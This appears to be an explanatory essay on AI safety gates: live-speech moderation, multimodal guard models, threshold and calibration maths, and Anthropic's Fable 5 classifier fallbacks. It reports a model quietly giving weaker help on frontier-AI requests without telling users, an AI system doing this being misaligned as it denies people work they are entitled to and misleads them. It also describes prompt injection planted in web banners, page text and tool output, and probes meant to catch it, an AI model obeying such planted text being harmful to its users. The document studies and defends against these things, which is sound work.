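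AudioGuard therefore still has a large lead on recognizing voices despite these errors, provided the separate sound and content scores are right. The exact joint scores are much less reliable, and so are the paper's averages across benchmarks, which are calculated from them.

### Live speech

A service that generates a voice-over can check the finished file before the customer gets it, but in a live conversation the user hears each word almost as soon as the model produces it. An application can erase text from a screen, perhaps before the user has read it, but it can't withdraw sound that has already played.

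A speech gate has little time to run. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o responded to speech in 0.32 seconds on average, about as fast as a person. AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per clip, more than four times as long.

One option is for the service to hold back each stretch of speech until the gate has checked it. Suppose the gate needs two seconds of speech to make a judgment and 1.4 seconds to process it. If the model generates speech no faster than playback, the user waits an extra 3.4 seconds for the first word. Later stretches can play without gaps if the checks keep up, but the wait returns with every new reply. Generating speech faster than playback would shorten the two seconds spent collecting speech, but not the 1.4 seconds of processing.

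Delay is especially harmful in a full-duplex system, which listens and speaks at the same time. GPT-Live, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026, decides many times per second whether to speak, listen, pause or interrupt. It also produces sounds like "mhmm" while the user is talking, and an "mhmm" delayed by three seconds would interrupt a different sentence.

Another option is to check the text before a machine speaks it. This was easy in the original ChatGPT Voice, which used three models in sequence to transcribe the user's speech, write a reply and read it aloud. A text gate could check the whole reply before the last model started. However, this arrangement slows the conversation, and information such as tone can get lost between the models. A text check also can't detect faults in the voice itself, because the audio hasn't been generated yet.

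Newer models produce speech directly, but some text is still available. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), GPT-Live-1 supplies transcripts of the user's speech and the text of its own replies. It can also hand difficult questions to a separate text model. In OpenAI's sample code, that model's answer goes to the developer's application as text before the application passes it to GPT-Live-1. A developer could run a text gate there while the voice model keeps the conversation going, so the user might not notice the delay. But the gate would check only the answers to questions that GPT-Live-1 hands over, and GPT-Live-1 could still add something of its own when it speaks.

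GPT-Live-1.1, available to developers since November 20, 2026, also lets them choose the model that does this background work, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026). OpenAI says the new version recognizes letters and digits more reliably, which could help a gate detect spoken card numbers or passwords.

The remaining option is to play the sound immediately and cut it off if the gate finds a violation. This keeps the conversation fast, but the user hears everything before the cut. If the voice speaks at 150 words per minute, a gate that takes 3.4 seconds to react lets through eight or nine words. Those words may be harmless if they begin a long set of instructions, but they are enough for a complete insult or threat. A false alarm is also more disruptive than in text, because the voice stops mid-sentence.

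### OpenAI's voice safeguards

GPT-4o, released in 2024, had checks on both transcripts and sound. OpenAI ran its existing moderation classifier on transcripts of what the user and the model said, and blocked output in certain severe categories. Other filters blocked output that contained music.

In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice, a fault that a transcript would not show. In one recording, it shouted "No!" and continued in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI allowed the model to use only preset voices and built an audio classifier that compared the model's speech with the chosen voice during generation. If the voices didn't match, the system blocked the output.

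OpenAI reports that this classifier had a recall of 1.0, with a precision of 0.96 in English (about one alarm in 25 was false) and 0.95 in other languages. The card doesn't give the share of test clips in which the voice changed. If it was half, the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of normal clips. At that rate, most alarms in live use would have been false, because real voice changes were rare.

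OpenAI also tested GPT-4o's own behavior by converting its text safety tests to speech. The model avoided unsafe answers in 100% of the spoken tests and 99% of the text tests, and avoided unnecessary refusals in 91% and 89%, respectively. The grader used only transcripts of the replies, and OpenAI acknowledges that synthetic questions may not capture intonation, background noise or several people talking at once. The results suggest that trained refusals carry over from text to speech, but they don't show that the model handles risks specific to sound.

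GPT-Live's gate can respond in more ways. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), it checks both sides of the conversation as it unfolds. If it detects possibly unsafe content, it can steer the model toward a safer reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of help as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call. Steering is probably the least disruptive, because the conversation continues and the user may not notice the gate acted. Separate monitors for biological and chemical risks can also end a call or degrade the service for people who repeatedly abuse it.

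The card's figures measure the model's replies to difficult prompts. Some prompts came from recordings that users had agreed to share, and OpenAI generated others from its safety policies. The card doesn't define the scores, but they are presumably the share of replies that a grader judged safe. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode (AVM), the system it replaced.

| Subject | Users' prompts: AVM | Users' prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Generated prompts: AVM | Generated prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
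|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

GPT-Live-1 did much better on illicit behavior. It did slightly worse on emotional reliance with users' prompts, but OpenAI says that drop was not statistically significant. The emotional reliance score may be lower on users' prompts than on generated ones because users' prompts often came with longer conversations and repeated attempts to steer the model.

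The comparison favors the new model because OpenAI built the tests around cases the old models handled badly. An equally good model that failed on different prompts would look like an improvement. This bias probably doesn't explain a jump from 0.63 to 0.97, but it could explain some of the smaller gains.

None of these scores measures the gate's error rate. The card doesn't give the share of unsafe speech that the live checks catch, how much unsafe speech the user hears before an interruption, or how many harmless calls the system ends. OpenAI's internal and external testers also worked with the system-level safeguards switched off, because they were testing the model's training. The scores apply to the July version, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for GPT-Live-1.1.

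## One guard model for text, images and sound, or several

AudioGuard runs one classifier on the sound and another on the transcript, then combines their scores with rules. A service that accepts text, images, video and sound could extend this design with a separate guard for each, or use a single guard model that takes in everything at once. The main argument for a single model is that some violations exist only in the combination of inputs.

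### Combined harm

Combined harm occurs when a text and an image are each allowed but together break the policy. Suppose a school's messaging service bans insults, and a student sends a classmate a photograph of a walrus with the caption "You look like this in the morning". The combination is an insult, even though the photograph would be fine in a biology lesson and the caption would be a compliment under a picture of a sunrise.

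If the service has separate filters for text and images, it blocks a message when

s_T > τ_T or s_I > τ_I

where s_T and s_I are the scores for the text and the image, and each τ is a threshold. To allow the compliment, the service needs a text threshold at or above the caption's score. To allow the biology lesson, it needs an image threshold at or above the walrus's score. With those thresholds, neither filter blocks the insult. An operator can catch it only by also blocking the compliment or the lesson, however good the two filters are.

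Adding the scores and using one threshold τ doesn't solve the problem. A second caption, "You look nothing like this in the morning", is harmless with the walrus and rude with the sunrise. If the two captions have scores a and b, the walrus has score w and the sunrise has score r, then blocking both insults requires a + w > τ and b + r > τ, so a + b + w + r must be more than 2τ. Allowing the two harmless messages requires a + r ≤ τ and b + w ≤ τ, so the same sum must be at most 2τ, which is a contradiction.

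Rules like AudioGuard's can avoid this problem because they combine labels that describe an item instead of scores for how bad it is. An image classifier with the label "animal" and a text classifier with the label "compares the reader to the picture" could together catch the walrus message. But someone has to foresee the combination and train classifiers for both labels, and some combinations are hard to foresee. Zhu and colleagues give the example of the words "I want to fly" with a picture of a person on a rooftop, which may express suicidal intent.

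### OmniGuard

Zhu and colleagues built OmniGuard, released in December 2025, to judge such combinations directly. It comes in versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters, both based on Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model that takes in text, images, video and sound. The researchers collected more than 210,000 examples with safety labels and, for the unsafe ones, the violated categories. Larger models were then given the correct labels and wrote a reason for each, which is easier than working out the label themselves.

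Training minimizes the sum of three errors:

L_total = L_cls + L_cat + L_critique

The terms cover the safe/unsafe label, the categories and the written reason. OmniGuard returns all three for a new item. The table shows average F1 for the 7-billion-parameter model before training, after training on labels alone, and after training on labels and reasons.

| Material | Before training | Labels only | Labels and reasons |
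|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.6% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| Images | 56.3% | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| Video | 66.5% | 79.8% | 81.4% |
| Sound | 54.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the labels. The reasons add only one or two points, and writing them takes time. They seem to matter more when text is combined with another signal. On two of the three tests of such combinations, training on labels alone made the model less accurate than before training, while training with reasons improved it on all three. The paper reports only accuracy for these tests, which is its stated practice when a benchmark contains only unsafe items. On such a benchmark, a model that flagged everything would score 100%.

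OmniGuard's average score for sound combines very different results. It scored 87.8% on text prompts read aloud by software, but 43.7% on MuTox, a dataset of toxic speech.

Some of the paper's other figures are questionable. For each of its three image datasets, it lists as many test items as training items (8,109, 1,999 and 4,571). This may be a copying error, but if the researchers tested on their training images, the image scores mean little. The smaller model's F1 of 92.3% on one video test is also inconsistent with its reported accuracy of 82.0%, because with accuracy a, F1 can't exceed 2a / (1 + a), which is 90.1% here.

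A single model can also apply what it learns from one kind of signal to another. When Zhu and colleagues left one kind out of training, F1 on that kind fell by an average of only 1.7 points. The averages they report, which exclude sound, show a drop of 2.4 points. Separate guards can't transfer learning in this way. However, Qwen2.5-Omni could already process all four kinds of signal before the safety training began.

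### GuardReasoner-Omni and the video results

*GUARDREASONER-OMNI* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach but has the model reason before giving its verdict. The first version, from February 2026, handles text, images and video, and was trained on 148,000 examples. A revised version adds sound and uses 181,000 examples.

In training, the model first learns to imitate step-by-step reasoning written by a larger model. It then practices on examples that it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others, and earns a reward for correct verdicts. The first version gave half a point for labeling the prompt correctly and half a point for labeling the response correctly. It also gave a small bonus for longer reasoning when the model had made a mistake. The revised version instead rewarded short, correct reasoning, which cut the average output from about 280 tokens to 177 without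 lowering F1.

GuardReasoner-Omni returns its reasoning, a label for the prompt and a label for the response. It has no separate field for the category, so an operator has to read the reasoning to find out which kind of rule an item broke.

The first version's most striking result is for video, where Llama Guard 4 had an overall F1 of 19.7%. These are the scores on the four tests without accompanying text:

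| Video test | Llama Guard 4 | GuardReasoner-VL 7B | GuardReasoner-Omni 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | 9.3% | 73.8% | 91.7% |
| XD-Violence | 17.8% | 85.8% | 95.7% |
| HarmVideo | 20.9% | 73.6% | 95.5% |
| Fake Video Corpus | 17.4% | 61.6% | 67.9% |

Llama Guard 4 can't process video, so the researchers gave it 16 evenly spaced frames from each video and counted the video as flagged if it flagged any frame. Its low scores are more likely due to its policy than to this method, because GuardReasoner-VL, an earlier guard for text and images, was tested the same way and did far better. Meta designed Llama Guard 4 for conversations, and footage of a street fight may not break its rules. The 19.7% result is a good reason not to use Llama Guard 4 to screen video, but it is weak evidence about whether one model can cover several kinds of signal.

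GuardReasoner-Omni's reported scores probably overstate its performance. The researchers built the HarmVideo test from a random 20% of three video collections and trained the model on the rest, so the test videos closely resemble the training videos. GuardReasoner-Omni leads GuardReasoner-VL by 22 points on HarmVideo, but by 6 on the Fake Video Corpus, the only one of the four tests whose source isn't in the listed training data.

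The revised version shows smaller gains where good alternatives exist. On text prompts, its 3-billion-parameter model scored 83.8%, slightly below the 84.3% scored by a text-only version of Qwen3Guard. On spoken prompts, the larger model scored 86.0%, compared with 83.6% for Qwen3-Omni, a general model with no special safety training.

### The case for separate parts

Separate guards often need less computation and run faster. A text message needs only a small text guard, whereas GuardReasoner-Omni writes an average of 177 tokens of reasoning before giving a verdict. An operator can also replace one part, such as the speech recognizer, without changing the rest. Retraining a single model can change its verdicts on every kind of input, so an operator would have to retest them all after each update. For example, when text was left out of OmniGuard's training, its score on spoken prompts also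 fell.

Rules that combine separate scores are also easier to audit. With AudioGuard, an operator can see which score crossed which threshold. A written explanation may not be what produced the verdict. OmniGuard's output format puts the label first and the explanation last, and if the model writes them in that order, the explanation can't have influenced the label.

Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, had a gate made mostly of separate parts. According to OpenAI's September 2025 system card, classifiers checked the prompt before generation. Afterwards, safety models checked video frames, an audio transcript and a written description of the scene. A reasoning model that can process more than one kind of input then evaluated the output. This model was probably the part most likely to detect harm that arises from the combination of images, sound and text.

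OpenAI tested the whole system on thousands of adversarial prompts. Recall ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm, and the false rejection rate ranged from 0.9% for extremism and hate to 5.4% for self-harm. Self-harm's high rates on both measures are consistent with OpenAI having set a lower threshold for that category. The card doesn't give results for each part of the system or for combined harm.

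OpenAI has shut down Sora. Its *Sora 2 is here* (2025) now carries a notice that the product has been unavailable since April 26, 2026. Developers' access was due to end on September 24, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company may bring it back.

### Harm diluted by harmless material

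Generators that accept several inputs at once are a natural place to test a single guard model. Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *MULTI2AV-SAFETY*, assembled 11,024 harmful requests for systems that make video with sound. Each request contains two, three or four of the following: text, an image, a recording and a video. The researchers sorted the requests by how many of the inputs are harmful on their own:

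- None are harmful in 1,450 requests. This is combined harm, which the researchers call "composed".
- Some but not all are harmful in 7,224 requests, which they call "diluted" harm.
- All are harmful in the remaining 2,350.

A single guard model is more likely to miss a harmful input when harmless ones accompany it. When Jiang and colleagues kept one harmful input and added more and more harmless ones, GuardReasoner-Omni's recall fell from 73% to 56% and Qwen3-Omni's from 79% to 60%. Separate filters would not have this problem, since the score for a harmful picture doesn't depend on what comes with it.

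Jiang and colleagues built their own guard, PerceptGuard, to handle both kinds of harm. During training, the model scores each input alone and then the whole request. Let r_J be the score for the whole request, r_max the highest score for any single input, and r_h the score of the harmful input when there is exactly one. Training penalizes the model when it breaks the condition that applies:

- Combined harm: r_J ≥ r_max + 0.2
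- One harmful input among harmless ones: r_J ≥ r_h − 0.05
- Harmless inputs that are also harmless together: r_J ≤ r_max + 0.05

Suppose the walrus picture scores 0.05 and its caption 0.10. The model should then give the message at least 0.30, so a score of 0.12 incurs a penalty of 0.18. If the sunrise picture also scores 0.05, the compliment should score no more than 0.15.

PerceptGuard also learns to write reasons, but in normal use it reads the request once and returns only a score. When it was trained on labels alone, its recall on the 11,024 requests was 71.4%. Recall rose to 76.2% when the three conditions were added, to 82.2% when written reasons were added as well, and to 86.1% with the further addition of labels for how a request disguises its purpose. Written reasons can therefore improve a guard without slowing it down in use. The last gain is less convincing, because those labels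 use the same four groups as the benchmark.

The researchers also ran PerceptGuard on 32 existing tests, 24 that cover requests and 8 that cover responses. The table gives F1 scores, weighted by the size of each test.

| Material | Shieldstral | Qwen3Guard | Qwen3-Omni | GuardReasoner-Omni | PerceptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 78.5% | 75.1% | 76.9% | 83.8% | 83.0% |
| Images | 74.5% | – | 27.6% | 76.9% | 80.0% |
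| Video | – | – | 1.1% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| Sound, with or without text | – | – | 83.6% | 85.9% | 89.3% |
| Text and image | 51.8% | 71.7% | 53.9% | 96.8% | 98.9% |
| Text and video | 42.1% | 55.2% | 58.4% | 74.4% | 87.7% |
| All requests | 63.4% | 70.5% | 62.8% | 86.2% | 89.0% |
| All responses | 62.3% | 64.0% | 66.2% | 72.8% | 74.8% |

PerceptGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni have an advantage here over the other three because the tests follow GuardReasoner-Omni's own evaluation, and PerceptGuard was trained partly on GuardReasoner-Omni's training data. This probably contributed to scores as high as 98.9% on text with images.

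The models also differ widely in how often they reject harmless requests, which F1 does not show. Of 550 harmless requests with several inputs, PerceptGuard wrongly flagged 47 (8.55%), Qwen3-Omni 56 (10.18%) and GuardReasoner-Omni 132 (24.00%). The gap between the first two could be chance, but PerceptGuard also caught 86% of the harmful requests, against 61% for Qwen3-Omni. GuardReasoner-Omni would be hard to use in a product if it blocked harmless requests at the same rate there.

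### Whether a guard uses both signals

A good score on pairs of text and images doesn't prove that a guard model uses both. In the tests above, Qwen3Guard scored 71.7% on such pairs without access to the images, well ahead of Shieldstral and Qwen3-Omni, which received both. Many of the violations must be detectable from the text alone.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HAZARDARENA*, measured the contribution of each signal by removing it. Their guard is a general model for text and images that stops a robot if it judges the task hazardous. The tasks come in matched sets that need the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop.

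| Model | Input | Recall | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Instruction only | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Instruction and image | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Instruction only | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Instruction and image | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image only | 0.24 | 0.13 |

With only the instruction, both models found nearly all the hazards. Adding the image about halved the false rejections but also lowered recall. Chen and colleagues conclude that the guard is most reliable with both the instruction and the image. Recall minus the false rejection rate, a rough measure of how well a guard separates hazards from safe tasks, rises with the image from 0.70 to 0.72 for the smaller model and from 0.67 to 0.70 for the larger one. The image may have made the models more reluctant to flag anything without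 giving them much information about the hazard. A higher threshold on the instruction alone might have had a similar effect.

The poor results for images alone are unsurprising because a picture of a kitchen doesn't show what the robot is about to do. The instruction usually does, because it names the objects, so this is a weak test of combined harm. A better test would keep the caption and change only the picture, as with the walrus and the sunrise, because a guard that gives both messages the same verdict is ignoring the picture.

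Judging combined harm is difficult even for models that aren't under time pressure. Jiang and colleagues had three AI models judge the generated videos, and all three agreed on only 62% of them. The researchers found that the models missed harm that came from picture and sound together, so they used three human experts instead, who all agreed on 96%.

### Using both designs

Separate filters can't catch harm that comes from combining text, images or sound without also blocking harmless messages, and the single guard models tested so far miss harmful material when it appears among harmless material. An operator can cover both kinds of harm by running separate filters and a single guard model, and blocking a request if either flags it. This setup rejects more harmless requests. If the filters wrongly block 3% of harmless requests and the guard model wrongly blocks 8.55%, together they block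 between 8.55% and 11.55%.

A cascade, the usual way to save money, doesn't work well here. Separate filters that pass on only suspicious requests will rarely pass on combined harm, because each part of it looks harmless. The combined guard therefore has to check every request that contains more than one kind of signal. The average cost is c₁ + p × c₂, as in a cascade, but p is now the share of such requests.

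Suppose the combined guard uses ten times as much compute as the filters, so c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 10. In a chat service where 10% of requests include a picture or recording along with text, the average compute per request is 2, compared with 10 for running the combined guard on everything. In a video generator where every request has several inputs, the average is 11, which is more than the combined guard would use alone.

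Whether the combined guard is worth the money depends on how common combined harm is in real traffic, which none of these tests measures. Combined harm makes up 13% of the requests in Multi2AV-Safety because of how the researchers built the set. They also tested each specialized guard alone. Shieldstral caught 40% of the harmful requests without access to the recordings or videos, and a guard for sound running beside it would have caught some of the rest. A fair test would compare PerceptGuard with a full set of good separate guards, but their combined recall on these requests is unknown.

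## Thresholds and the cost of false rejections

PerceptGuard's false rejection rate of 8.55% holds only at the threshold its developers used. A higher threshold would block fewer harmless requests but miss more violations. To set the threshold, an operator has to decide how many harmless requests they are willing to block to catch one more violation.

### Choosing a threshold

The simplest way to set a threshold is to limit how much harmless traffic the gate may flag. An operator collects, say, 20,000 harmless requests, scores them and sorts the scores. If the gate may flag 0.5% of them, the threshold is the score that only the top 100 exceed. The operator then runs the gate on known violations to measure its recall at that threshold.

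This method needs no labeled violations to set the threshold, and the scores only have to rank requests correctly. But the limit on false rejections doesn't reflect the harm a missed violation would do. A homework service could set the same 0.5% limit for swearing and for self-harm, although missing a self-harm message is much worse.

The other method assigns a cost to each kind of error. Let p be the probability that a request is a violation, C_reject the cost of blocking an allowed request and C_accept the cost of letting a violation through. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the gate blocks the request, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_reject, because blocking is a mistake only when the request was allowed. If the gate lets it through, the expected cost is p × C_accept. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

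(1 − p) × C_reject < p × C_accept

Adding p × C_reject to both sides gives C_reject < p × (C_reject + C_accept), so the gate should block when

p > C_reject / (C_reject + C_accept)

If a missed violation and a false rejection are equally bad, the gate should block a request when it is more than 50% likely to be harmful. If a missed violation is 99 times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold drops to 1%, so the gate should block even a request that is 98% likely to be harmless.

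The threshold depends only on how bad one type of error is relative to the other, so an operator doesn't need to express either in money. Anything that makes a false rejection less harmful lowers the threshold. A fallback does this because a wrongly flagged user still gets an answer.

Fallback also makes a correct flag less useful, since the weaker model may give some help with a harmful request. If C_fallback is the cost of that help, the threshold becomes

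C_reject / (C_reject + C_accept − C_fallback)

If the weaker model would do as much harm as the main one, the threshold is 1 and the gate should never act.

### The same gate on live traffic

On its test set, where one prompt in five was a violation, the example gate had 90% recall and a false rejection rate of 5%. Suppose an operator runs it on a million live requests, of which 100 are violations.

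| | Gate blocks | Gate lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Allowed requests | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
| Total | 50,085 | 949,915 | 1,000,000 |

The gate is unchanged, but only 90 of the 50,085 blocked requests are violations, so precision is 0.18%. F1 is 2 × 90 / (2 × 90 + 49,995 + 10), or about 0.004.

| Measure | Test set | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
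| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 82% | 0.18% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.004 |
| Flag rate | 22% | 5.0% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 95.0% |

Recall is measured only on violations, and the false rejection rate only on requests that should be allowed, so neither changes with the proportion of violations. The other measures combine both groups, so they do change. Accuracy is misleading when violations are rare, even if it looks stable. If one request in 10,000 is a violation, a gate that let everything through would be 99.99% accurate.

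A gate's recall and false rejection rate in testing carry over to live use only if live requests resemble the test items. The false rejection rate is often lower in live use because many benchmarks are full of harmless prompts that look dangerous, while most requests to an ordinary chatbot don't look dangerous. Recall may also be lower, because people trying to get past a gate can reword their requests until they succeed.

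For half of the blocked requests to be violations, this gate could wrongly block only 90 of the 999,900 allowed requests, or about one in 11,000. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for their final system. Even at that rate, this gate would block 500 requests in a million, of which at most 100 could be violations.

A threshold can be right even if its precision is low. The table below shows the error rates of three hypothetical thresholds an operator could choose from. The last three columns give the total cost per million requests if a false rejection costs 1 and a missed violation costs 100, 1,000 or 10,000.

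| Threshold | Recall | False rejection rate | Miss costs 100 | Miss costs 1,000 | Miss costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 5% | 50,995 | 59,995 | 149,995 |
| Medium | 80% | 1% | 11,999 | 29,999 | 209,999 |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 5,000 | 41,000 | 401,000 |

The high threshold does the least total harm when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false rejection, the medium one when it is 1,000 times as bad, and the low one when it is 10,000 times as bad. The low threshold is the best of the three in that last case even though it blocks almost 50,000 harmless requests to stop 90 violations.

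### Calibration

The cost rule uses a probability, so an operator can apply it directly to a gate's score only if the score is calibrated. A score is calibrated if about 80% of the items with scores near 0.8 are violations, about 30% of those with scores near 0.3, and so on. To check calibration, a tester groups items by score and compares each group's average score with its share of violations.

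A score calibrated on a test set can be far off in live use, because the base rate is different. Suppose the example gate, calibrated on its test set, gives an item a score of 0.90. The odds of a violation are then 9 to 1. The prior odds were 1 to 4, the ratio of violations to allowed prompts in that set, so the item's content multiplied the odds by 9 / 0.25, or 36.

In the live traffic the odds start at 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 36 gives a probability of about 0.36%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false rejection, the gate should let this item through despite its score of 0.90. The general correction is

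live odds = test odds × (live base odds / test base odds)

Correcting a threshold for the live base rate assumes that violations and allowed items look the same in live traffic as in the data used to set the threshold. It also requires an estimate of the live base rate, which is hard to get when violations are rare. An operator who limits the flag rate instead avoids the problem, because that method uses only the ranking of the scores.

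The base rate also differs between users. A question about growing a virus is less likely to be a violation if it comes from a vaccine laboratory that the provider has verified, so the same score should count for less. Anthropic tries to reduce false rejections partly by "factoring in a range of account trust signals", according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. It also offers verified cybersecurity and life sciences organizations access with fewer restrictions.

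### Flag rate and false rejection rate

If b is the base rate, then

flag rate = b × recall + (1 − b) × false rejection rate

When violations are rare, the first term is tiny and the flag rate almost equals the false rejection rate. In the live example, they are 5.0085% and 5%. An operator can then estimate the false rejection rate from the flag rate in the gate's logs, without labeling any requests. On the test set, this method would have given 22% instead of 5%.

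The flag rate is also an upper limit on the share of traffic wrongly blocked, so a gate that flags 0.1% of all traffic can't have wrongly blocked more than 0.1% of it. But a low flag rate doesn't show that a gate is accurate, since a gate that never acts has a flag rate of zero. A sudden rise doesn't show that a gate has become worse, either. If an automated attack increases violations from 0.01% to 10% of traffic, the example gate's flag rate rises from 5% to 13.5%, with no change in its false rejection rate.

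### What AUC leaves out

Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't require a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false rejection rate as the threshold moves. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen allowed item, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

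AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is easier to compare across datasets than F1. But it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, and it can't show whether the scores are calibrated.

AUC can also rank the wrong gate higher. Suppose gate A scores 1% of harmless requests above every violation, and ranks every violation above the other 99%. Its AUC is 0.99. Gate B scores 90% of violations above every harmless request, but separates the other 10% from harmless requests no better than chance. Its AUC is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.95.

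On the million live requests, gate A can't catch any violations without also blocking about 10,000 harmless requests, while gate B can catch 90 of the 100 violations without blocking any harmless ones. AUC gives weight to every threshold, including those that block half of all harmless traffic, but an operator facing rare violations can use only thresholds that block very little of it.

A high AUC can also come from the wrong cue. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) reports this for probes for computer-use agents, which operate a computer by reading screenshots and other data and may follow malicious instructions planted in a web page. The researchers replayed 80 recorded web tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for text and images, and planted an instruction at one step of each. The instruction appeared as a banner on the screenshot in one version of the test, in the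 page's underlying text in another, and in a tool's output in the third.

A linear probe trained on the model's activations to distinguish altered steps from untouched ones was tested on 20 unseen tasks. Its AUC on banners was 0.998, and it could catch 95% of the malicious banners while flagging 0.5% of the clean steps.

The researchers then changed the content of the banners and kept the position, font and color the same, without retraining the probe:

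| Banner | AUC against clean steps | AUC of malicious banners against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Colored rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe's scores didn't reliably separate malicious instructions from gibberish. It seems to respond mostly to banners full of text. It may also respond somewhat to meaning, because the malicious banner scored higher than the harmless instruction in 90% of matched pairs. But the harmless instructions, such as a cookie notice, had a median score of 0.998 out of 1, so a gate built on this probe would probably block many ordinary web pages. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used only 20 tasks and five harmless wordings.

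The probe's AUC was only 0.705 and 0.771 on the two text versions. A much simpler classifier, given four numbers for each step, scored 1.000. One of the numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, and planted text always makes a prompt longer. A live gate has no clean version to compare with, so the perfect score reflects the design of the test.

Li and colleagues also tried the probe as a gate. They used a separate set of tasks to choose thresholds at which the probe would flag 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of clean steps. That set had only 12 tasks, or roughly 110 steps, so the 1% threshold depended on about one step.

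At the 1% threshold, the share of banner-altered steps at which the agent's output contained the planted instruction fell from 100% to 10%. The agent's success rate on clean steps was 0.5% both with and without the gate. That rate was too low to be a useful test of the gate's side effects, because the ungated agent almost never produced an action in the required format. Even a gate that stopped the agent at every step would have lowered its success rate by only half a percentage point.

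The 100% starting figure is doubtful too. The agent often repeated text it had just read, and the scoring counted any output containing the instruction, whether or not the agent was acting on it. Li and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from the gating results. To measure how much useful work a gate prevents, a tester needs an agent that can do the job without the gate.

### A trade in image generation

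According to unconfirmed figures for the image generator that OpenAI built into GPT-4o in 2025, adding the chat model's own refusals to the other safeguards cut unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. The web page for OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) has an introduction but no test results.

If the first pair are shares of risky prompts and the second pair shares of legitimate ones, the refusals prevent 16 unsafe results per 1,000 risky prompts and wrongly block 85 more users per 1,000 legitimate prompts. With equal numbers of each, the trade is worthwhile if an unsafe result is at least 5.3 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If only 1% of live prompts are risky, the ratio has to be at least

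(0.085 × 0.99) / (0.016 × 0.01) ≈ 526

Given the same test results, the extra refusals could therefore be worthwhile for a service that attracts a lot of abuse but not for one that doesn't.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 but has stricter safeguards. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to selected organizations. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model). Flagged requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was supposed to see a notice.

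Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. This flag rate is per session, and a session can contain many requests. It also averages over people who do very different work. Most requests about biology and chemistry triggered a fallback, so a biologist might have seen one on almost every question while a novelist never saw any.

Anthropic's reasoning in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) resembles the cost rule. The company sets its classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful, which it calls a "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected more false rejections, but accepted them so that it could release the model's other abilities sooner.

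Fallback limits the harm from a false rejection only when it is turned on. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that developers using Anthropic's interface have to turn it on for every request. Without that setting, a flagged request returns a refusal. If the code for a "try again" button leaves the setting out, the button can return a refusal where the original button would have returned an answer. Anthropic also reduced the financial cost of false rejections by not charging for the input when a classifier blocked a request before any output, and by discounting the input to the fallback model.

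In Anthropic's apps, one false alarm on Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 can switch a conversation to a weaker model, where it stays until the user switches back. The classifiers check files, search results and Claude's memory as well as the user's message, so something the user never typed can cause the switch.

### The invisible safeguard

Fable 5 initially had a different safeguard for requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building the systems used to train them. Under the original policy, which the blogger Willison quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Fable 5 answered these requests itself instead of falling back to another model, but Anthropic limited how effective it could be and didn't tell the user.

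Anthropic estimated that this restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). The figure covers only that restriction, not all fallbacks, so it can't be compared with the 5% of sessions.

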